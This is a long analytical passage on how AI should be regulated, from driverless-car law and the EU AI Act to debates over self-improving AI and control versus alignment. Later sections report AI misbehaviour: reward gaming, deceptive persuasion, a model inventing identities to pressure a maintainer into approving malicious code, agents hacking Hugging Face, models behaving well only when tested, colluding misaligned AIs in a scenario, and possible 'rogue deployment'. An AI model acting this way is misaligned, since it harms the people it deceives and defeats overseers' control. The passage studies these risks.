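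Regulators of driverless cars started with permits and reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and for deployment, and a separate state commission decides who may carry paying passengers. Since 2021 the federal highway safety agency has required companies to report crashes. Officials have also reinterpreted old terms. For example, Brundage and Bryson mention that the federal Department of Transportation told Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, that an autonomous car could itself count as the driver. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this approach as light-touch and "polycentric", meaning that several regulators share the work.

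Three driverless-car companies fared differently under ordinary vehicle law. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Arizona's governor suspended its tests, and in 2020 Uber sold the unit. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo expanded more cautiously and became the market leader, but it is subject to the same law. When its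 cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025, it filed a recall, which it carried out by updating the cars' software.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference in commercial success. That is plausible for Cruise, which lost its permits and then its market, but the sample is only a handful of companies, and Alphabet could afford to lose money for longer than most. Cars also suit this kind of regulation unusually well. A crash is visible, it happens within some state's jurisdiction, and it is clear whose car it was. That is why California could suspend Cruise after a single accident. A regulator who suspects that a chatbot is slowly making its users worse informed has no such event to act on.

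### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. At a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace, Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, compared the subject to "the law of the horse". Many cases involve horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses, but he argued that a course collecting them would be shallow because the principles that decide them belong to contract, tort and other general fields. Easterbrook advised lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computer networks. He also doubted that legislators could write good special rules for a technology they poorly understood. Chesterman gives the example of the American computer fraud statute of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

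Lawrence Lessig replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1999 that lawyers could learn something general from the internet. He distinguished four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built environment that makes some acts easy and others impossible. On the internet the architecture is software code, which companies can rewrite and governments can order them to rewrite. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not, so a law against selling pornography to children worked in shops but failed online until someone changed the code. Lessig's point also applies to AI, because a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests is regulating its users without a statute or court.

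In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo defined a technology as exceptional when its entry into the mainstream requires systematic change to law or legal institutions, either to preserve an existing balance of values or, if necessary, to replace it. He thought robots were likely to require such change because they can act physically in the world, they behave in ways their makers did not foresee (he called this emergence), and people respond to them as if they were social beings.

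Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, objected that a technology has no essential qualities that determine its law. What matters about a technology depends on how people use it, and uses change. For example, many lawyers in the 1990s saw anonymity as the internet's defining feature, but within two decades companies were using the internet to track people in more detail than had ever been possible.

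Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian scholar of law and technology, went further and argued that "technology" is a poor target for rules. Governments regulate to prevent harm, unfairness or market failure, and these reasons are the same whether or not a new technology is involved. A new technology creates difficulty when it makes the assumptions behind existing rules untrue. A rule may then cover too much or too little, leave people unsure whether it applies, or become pointless. This describes the problem of the "manned" ship better than any theory about the nature of AI does, and it gives legislators the practical task of finding the rules whose assumptions AI has made untrue.

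### Calo's definition as a test

If Balkin's and Bennett Moses's objections are right, they weaken Calo's list of qualities but not his definition, because the definition concerns the fit between a technology and the law at a given time. The definition amounts to an argument with four premises.

1. The technology is entering ordinary use.
2. Existing law strikes some balance of values in the areas the technology affects.
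3. If courts and agencies simply apply the existing rules to it, they upset that balance.
4. Only systematic change can restore or replace the balance; new interpretations and single amendments cannot.

Surveys of American workers show that AI meets the first condition. Negligence law illustrates the second. It makes people pay for harm they could have foreseen and avoided, which protects victims without making firms pay for every accident.

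The third premise depends on how often AI causes harm that nobody could foresee. Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had used GPT-3 for nine months before they discovered that it reasoned better when told to think step by step. If a developer similarly missed a dangerous ability in a later model, it could argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the victims would bear the loss. But courts already hold the keeper of a tiger liable for any harm it does, even if nobody could have predicted the particular attack. Judges or legislators could extend that rule to some AI systems without deciding whether an AI is itself an agent in law.

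The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, and whether it holds depends on the kind of AI. Existing agencies can regulate driverless cars with some new definitions and permits. A general-purpose model is harder to assign to an agency because the same model may assist a doctor, a bank and a criminal. A health regulator can examine what it does in hospitals, but no sector regulator is responsible for examining the model itself. Anderljung and Korinek therefore want a new federal body to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. For the riskiest, a company would have to submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Makers of aircraft and drugs must already do this. Anderljung and Korinek put the burden of proof on the company because it has far more expertise than the regulator.

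Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators should mostly watch how people use AI, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal phishing for passwords. Email filters and secure browsers stop more of these attacks than any restriction on what models write. The argument is convincing where each step of an attack looks innocent. It is weaker for a model that finds unknown security flaws in thousands of programs, because that capability is dangerous in itself. Defenders want that capability too, but a regulator could let them have it first by controlling access to the model.

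So AI inside a familiar product fails Calo's test, while the most capable general-purpose models arguably pass it, because they seem to need at least one new institution. Passing would still not establish any of the three breaks. Aviation, now the standard example of ordinary regulation, also passed, because it required systematic change to the law. An old common-law maxim gave landowners everything above their land up to the heavens, which would have made every flight a series of trespasses. In 1926 Congress gave the federal government power to certify aircraft and license pilots. In 1946 the Supreme Court rejected the maxim, though it still compensated a farmer whose chickens had died of fright when bombers flew low over his land.

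### The EU AI Act as product safety law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is an ambitious attempt to fit AI into existing legal forms. Its core follows the method the EU uses for machinery, toys and lifts. Legislators set essential requirements in general terms, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. A manufacturer that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the requirements. It checks its own product or has an independent body check it, then puts the CE mark on it. National authorities monitor products on the market. The Act also gives duties to a familiar set of parties, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists as providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

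The strictest of these duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these systems are safety components of products that EU law already covers. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. The Act also bans a few practices.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the same law also amended the rules on civil aviation and machinery, which shows how closely the Act is tied to product law. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems nine days before most of them would have taken effect. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in the Act's third annex and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products. New bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without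 their consent or depicts child sexual abuse apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This is a serious weakness in applying product safety law to AI. A standard for lifts rests on more than a century of engineering, and everyone agrees on what it means for a cable to hold. Experts have no comparable experience in judging whether humans adequately oversee software that ranks job applicants. Product safety law can still be the right way to regulate such systems, but it depends on good standards.

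General-purpose models pose a more basic problem for this design, because product law bases its rules on the purpose a manufacturer states for a product, and a language model has no particular purpose. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for such models. Legislators added a separate chapter during the negotiations, which requires neither a CE mark nor a stated use. Developers must document their models and respect copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A new AI Office within the Commission supervises compliance with these rules.

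By Calo's test, the EU treats high-risk systems as unexceptional and general-purpose models as at least partly exceptional. Lawyers have begun to do the same. The Institute for Law & AI has announced a scholarly commentary solely on the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which suggests that Europe now has something like a "law of the horse", a separate field of law for one technology.

### Disclosure in the states, review in Washington

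Two American states regulate the most capable models mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that made it similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

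These laws use ordinary regulatory tools. Neither state requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, and like financial disclosure rules, both laws address the problem that companies know more than the public does. Their target is unusual, however, because they define it by a technical property, the computing power used to train a model, which Bennett Moses warns against. Anderljung and Korinek, who favour such thresholds as a first step, concede that computing power is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. If researchers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the laws won't cover those models until legislators lower the threshold.

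The federal government has formally asked for even less. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers models with advanced hacking and cyber defence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Their developers may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

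Later oversight looked less voluntary. Anderljung and Korinek wrote in 2024 that it was unclear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a dangerous model was about to be deployed without safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls against Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this process should not become "the long-term default". In July the administration approved a broad launch.

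Adam Conner recounts these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. Conner's think tank opposes the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. There is direct evidence that Anthropic was compelled. Compulsion is only an inference in OpenAI's case, but a reasonable one, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

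Licensing would not in itself set AI apart from aircraft, but the way the government went about it does. An aircraft maker can read the standard it must meet and can challenge a refusal. The administration finished its framework for AI models in August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, had reported one planned exemption. An article in Just Security adds that officials could not lawfully require licences without statutory authority. The episode is evidence against equating existing law with restraint, because officials used export controls, an old instrument, to remove a product from the market under criteria that the public has not seen.

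The United States also has no AI counterpart to the FAA. The office that tests models began as the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the office had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate the office and how companies test models before release.

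New legislation is less certain. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. The state laws are not secure either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI rules for three years.

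### The Collingridge dilemma

A dispute about timing underlies these disputes about form. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to change when it is new, before anybody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Chesterman gives one example of regulating too early and one of regulating too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restricting it in 2001, and governments left social media alone for two decades and now struggle with its harms. In 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it was much too early to think about regulating AI. Brundage and Bryson replied that policy can matter most at an early stage, and that it includes standards and research funding as well as restrictions.

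AI's pace makes the dilemma worse. A government succeeds if it can write a rule and put it into effect after a harm becomes clear but before the technology is too entrenched to change. Faster technology shortens that period, but rulemaking takes as long as before. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application. Here, AI differs from other technologies in degree, and governments could narrow the difference by acting faster.

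In one respect, AI is easier to control after it is in wide use than most technologies are. A government that finds a fault in a car must wait for owners to bring it to a garage. Most people use the leading AI models on the developer's own computers, so the developer can alter or withdraw a model for all of them at once, as Anthropic had to do with Fable. But withdrawing a model becomes disruptive once others have built their work around it. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that AI then turns from a tool into infrastructure, and that rules on the safety and accuracy of each system do not address this dependence. This is the second part of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once people depend on it, and it also applied to railways and power grids.

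The dilemma would change in kind if each generation of models differed so much from the last that evidence about old harms was no guide to new ones, because regulators would never leave the early stage. The EU's experience gives this worry some support, since legislators had to add a chapter to the AI Act for systems that the original proposal did not address. But some of what regulators have learned would still be useful, because rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers apply whatever the next model does.

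It would also change in kind if the late stage brought a point of no return. This already happens when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy and no authority can recall it. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. A government that regrets such a release can still restrict the next model, so the loss is permanent but limited. But if it failed to regulate a system that nobody could switch off, it would not get the chance to restrict a next model.

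## The argument that capable AI stops being a tool

Rules for aircraft and medicines rely on an authority always being able to ground the aircraft or withdraw the medicine. People who expect a practical break think that authorities will not have this control over sufficiently capable AI. They think that such AI, unlike a hammer, which has power only while somebody holds it, will acquire power of its own and could use it against its builders' wishes.

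In an October 2025 talk, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He published the talk in his newsletter Import AI as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark compared people facing AI to himself as a child, when he would see frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, then turn on the light and find a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he thinks, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real.

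One of Clark's examples was a boat in a racing game. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI, where he then worked, trained a program to play the game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race, but went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because hitting the same few targets repeatedly earned more points. Clark sees little difference between that boat and a language model that developers reward for seeming helpful. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a similar boat, but they think that in the real world, agents designed this way will be more ineffective than dangerous.

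David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that suited it. The company's interests are a reason to check what Clark says, though they don't make it false. A bigger problem with his argument is that something can be mysterious without being powerful. Bakers don't fully understand their sourdough, for example, but they can still control it.

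### The argument step by step

*AI 2027* presents the rest of the argument as a story. Scott Alexander defends it in an essay for the AI Futures Project that disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, from slow diffusion to the idea that distant risks can wait. Together, the story and the essay make a case with four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will match the best people at nearly every intellectual task.
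2. It will then speed up its own development and become far more capable than people.
3. Greater capability will bring it power.
4. If its aims differ from those of its makers, other safeguards will not restrain it for long.
5. Something that has power and aims of its own, and that nobody can restrain, is not a tool. The continuity with earlier technologies therefore ends.

Alexander regards self-improvement as the main point of disagreement. In 2025, he and his colleagues expected AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years, and thought the resulting models would make any list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that within a couple of years people may share the world with agents smarter than anyone alive, whose drives may differ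 from those of any human overseer.

The argument also requires a real chance that nobody solves alignment in time, because a superhuman AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would in one sense still be a tool, though an extraordinarily powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that alignment is unsolved, so they mainly dispute other steps in the argument, denying that capability leads to power and that control requires alignment.

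### Tasks that a computer can check

After 2026 it is hard to name an intellectual task that AI will never do. AI systems have helped to prove mathematical conjectures. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check every line of a proof written in full formal detail. A developer can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times, have the program mark each attempt, and train the model to do more of whatever succeeded, all without waiting for an expert's opinion. Programming works similarly when the code has to pass a set of tests, which helps explain why AI became so good at both.

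Many tasks have no such check. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, and reasonable lawyers disagree about how to prepare a filing. They contend that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles what professionals do. They compare AI research to climbing a mountain and finding a higher peak behind what looked like the summit. For decades, researchers assumed that a machine able to pass the Turing test, by conversing like a person, would be humanlike in other important ways. Language models can now arguably pass it, and the test has lost most of its significance.

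The mathematical proofs count against part of this argument. Proving theorems is a large part of a mathematician's work, whereas a bar exam is a poor sample of a lawyer's, and the Riemann hypothesis was a research problem. The distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks is still useful, and AI research includes both. In a study by CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long, realistic tasks, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents had written. A program could have checked whether the agents' code ran, but experts were needed to judge whether the results were worth publishing. Leading conferences also reject most papers by people, so the study doesn't show that the agents are worse than an ordinary researcher.

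The first premise is stronger than the argument requires. An AI that wrote mediocre legal briefs could still accelerate AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments whose results a computer can score. If that research made the AI much more capable, it might later learn to write better briefs. For this reason, the 2027 scenario begins with programming, and broader abilities follow.

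### Whether improvement feeds on itself

AI that helps with AI research does not necessarily produce runaway progress. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to develop, and each later generation takes *f* times as long as the one before. If *f* is 0.7, the second generation takes a little over eight months and the third takes not quite six. All the generations together, however many there are, would take less than 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. In practice, a shortage of chips or electricity would end this acceleration, but perhaps only after AI had far surpassed people. If *f* is 1.2, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, each generation takes longer than the last, and progress slows even if AI does all the research.

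Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to expect delays. Hardware is costly, and some knowledge comes only from trials on people or institutions, as with new drugs and economic policies. They argue that society will not let AI developers run as many of these experiments as they like. They add that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually. Alexander agrees that the growth will be gradual but disputes the limit on knowledge. He writes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a model that learned efficiently enough might extract a great deal of social knowledge from them. Such a model could perhaps learn what persuades people, but it could hardly learn from conversations whether a new drug causes cancer after ten years. Still, a lack of medical knowledge need not stop AI from improving AI, so such bottlenecks mainly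 limit what AI can do afterwards.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether the loop has started. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speedup.

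METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old one, and AI's help made it roughly 60 percent faster than that. But METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. So AI has become a very effective assistant in AI research but is still far from doing the research alone.

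These figures are uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI was likely to improve fastest anyway. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) still considers the findings significant because the public has until now depended mainly on the companies for such information.

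Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a rival explanation for faster progress. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it studied, and attributed the acceleration to these models, whose scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. They could explain much of the speedup over the past few years, but they less easily explain the speedup at Anthropic, because METR's baseline period already includes the company's first reasoning models.

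### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision. Because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, it is better evidence of the direction of change than of the exact share. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a critic cited the figure among reasons to doubt that the company wants to slow down, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

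In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that this would yield about 2.8 times as much research, assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that research output follows the Cobb–Douglas function, a common economic formula. Output is then proportional to *C*^0.5 × *N*^0.5, where *C* is the amount of code and *N* is the amount of other work, so eight times as much code multiplies output by √8 if *N* stays the same.

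Kwa also considered the case where coding and other work have to increase in step. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers could only double their other work, by giving it the time they used to spend on code, so they could use at most twice as much code as before. An eightfold increase in code seems to rule out such a strict bottleneck, and Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output.

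The conclusion depends on each new line of code being worth as much as an old one. That is doubtful, because in the study of GitHub developers, eight times as many lines brought only 30 percent more releases. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the conclusion. But researchers may benefit more from disposable code than software companies do, because they can use it for one experiment and then delete it.

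### What the acceleration implies

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson thinks recent progress shows that models now supply far more labour than expected. This progress also counts against some economists' prediction that a fixed supply of computing power would stop extra labour from helping much. But computing power could still become a bottleneck once much more AI labour is competing for the same chips. Davidson therefore now considers it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that this would lead to an explosion in capabilities.

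Others draw more dramatic conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the current pace several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that *f* in the example above stays below 1 until then. One doubling of speed shows that AI can shorten the time between improvements, but not that it will keep doing so.

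Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the best rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

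Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, since their argument does not depend on how fast AI methods improve. But with one company's progress apparently doubling in speed, their case depends more on what AI can do with its capabilities.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and divide the feared catastrophe into two steps: AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and people then lose control because of that power. They say those who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step, and so try to align AI before it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

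Narayanan and Kapoor support this by comparing people now with people before civilisation. Human bodies and brains have hardly changed, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. To someone from the Stone Age, they would seem superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people. For example, if a new model can find weaknesses in a bank's software, the bank can use a similar model to find them first.

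AI might have an advantage over its users because of its speed. In chess, people can add little to a machine's play because it calculates so much faster than they do. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that few important tasks require such speed, and that engineers can automate just the fast part of those that do. In a nuclear power station, for example, automatic systems react within moments while human operators keep control of the plant as a whole.

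The comparison assumes that the AI assisting a person acts in that person's interest. Alexander describes a branch of the 2027 scenario in which the United States and China each rely on AI to defend them against the other's AI. Both systems are misaligned, and they make a deal with each other instead. A person assisted by such an AI is weaker than the comparison suggests, because the help may stop when it matters most. If humans became powerful by making and using tools, an AI agent that writes its own software might do the same, so the history of tools doesn't settle the question either.

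AI might also gain power because people give it some. A company that lets AI run its purchasing from start to finish saves the cost of supervision, and its competitors may feel they have to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this temptation will always exist, but argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. This is plausible for an AI that performs badly. But the risk of mistakes offers little protection against an AI that does excellent work for years and has aims its owners would reject, because its profits would give them no reason to suspect it.

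### Forecasting and persuasion

Skill at forecasting and persuasion would do a lot to turn an AI's capability into power. An AI that predicts events better than anyone else can outmanoeuvre its rivals, and one that can talk people into harming themselves can do physical harm without a body. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. They believe that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, which intelligence can't remove, and that people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

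Alexander sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and doubts that a "human level" exists. Exceptional people keep surpassing those everyone thought were the best. Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting formally in the 1980s and found "superforecasters" who beat earlier experts. The website Metaculus later found ways to beat individual forecasters by combining many forecasts. Someone who said in 1980 that forecasting had reached its limit would have been proved wrong more than once. But this history shows only that people had not reached the limit before, and Alexander admits in a footnote that forecasting might be at its limit now.

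The Forecasting Research Institute tests the first prediction with ForecastBench, which asks people and models for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so models cannot have seen the answers in training. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. It extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

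A tie would be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is only that AI will not do meaningfully better. If AI scores levelled off near those of the best people, that would be striking evidence for a limit set by chance, but if they kept rising past that level, the prediction would fail. ForecastBench is an imperfect test because it includes many questions about economic and other data as well as geopolitics, and because the prediction compares AI with a team of trained people using simple software. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in an open forecasting tournament on Metaculus with more than 500 entrants.

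Persuasion is harder to test because experimenters cannot ethically talk people into serious harm. Most studies measure opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. They found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor object that even tests of whether people will give something up, such as a £20 bonus to charity, involve things that people often do willingly.

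*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to the prediction. The researchers paid 1,242 people to take part in a quiz with a bonus for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer each quiz taker towards a right or wrong answer, and the human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. Quiz takers followed the model about 68 percent of the time and the human persuaders about 60 percent. The model's lead was about ten percentage points when the goal was a wrong answer, and quiz takers who believed it earned less as a result.

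This result is evidence against the prediction as worded, since the model beat motivated people at getting others to act against their own interest. But the human persuaders had no special training, the sums were small, and the quiz takers did not realise they were giving up money. Deceiving someone about a fact is easier than convincing them to do something plainly harmful. More serious attempts have since occurred outside such experiments. Bot Mutiny mentions a 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. One attempt cannot show whether AI is better at this than a human fraudster, though AI can make more attempts.

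### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods from other branches of engineering, including audits, monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, automatic stops, and limits on what a system can reach. These methods lie between relying on AI to have good aims, which they do not do, and requiring a person to approve every action. They are sceptical of that requirement because the person tends to approve actions without properly checking them, or the firm loses business to a competitor that skips the approval.

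Philosophers illustrate the fear of misalignment with an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world to get more material. "AI as Normal Technology" replies that nobody would give such a system the opportunity. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to succeed at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so those that follow instructions too literally should fail early.

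Events in 2026 partly support this. After a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). But some of the systems had reached the outside world before anyone stopped them. In one case that Benton cites, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The early failures led to corrections, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the failures were not confined to minor tasks.

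Passing early tests is weaker evidence of safety if a system can recognise them and behave well only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no employer can do with an employee, and can use other AI to detect deception. Alexander thinks this underestimates AI as an opponent. Ordinary computer security works when people know who their friends are and their enemies have limited resources. An intelligence service cannot assume either, so it secures its computers and also tries to make sure that its own agents are loyal. Alexander compares alignment to this check on loyalty. He still values control for systems near the human level, because it gives people time to find something better.

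The two sides also disagree about how seriously to take a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could reveal this. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled it out. They say nuclear war is different because more observation would not remove the uncertainty. Alexander replies that nuclear forecasts also depend on unknown facts and vary widely. He also notes that in early March 2020, some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as unlikely because it required unproven assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition does not imply that a speculative risk is small, and the asteroid was worth tracking because astronomers did not yet know whether it would hit.

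Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk from the company's own models. It argues that they probably lack strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It also lists ways in which the company could be mistaken, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

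In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

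The finding is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but it gives Narayanan and Kapoor less support than it seems to. They expect control to work because people design good controls, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues attribute the low risk mostly to what the models cannot yet do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an earlier study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That study concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

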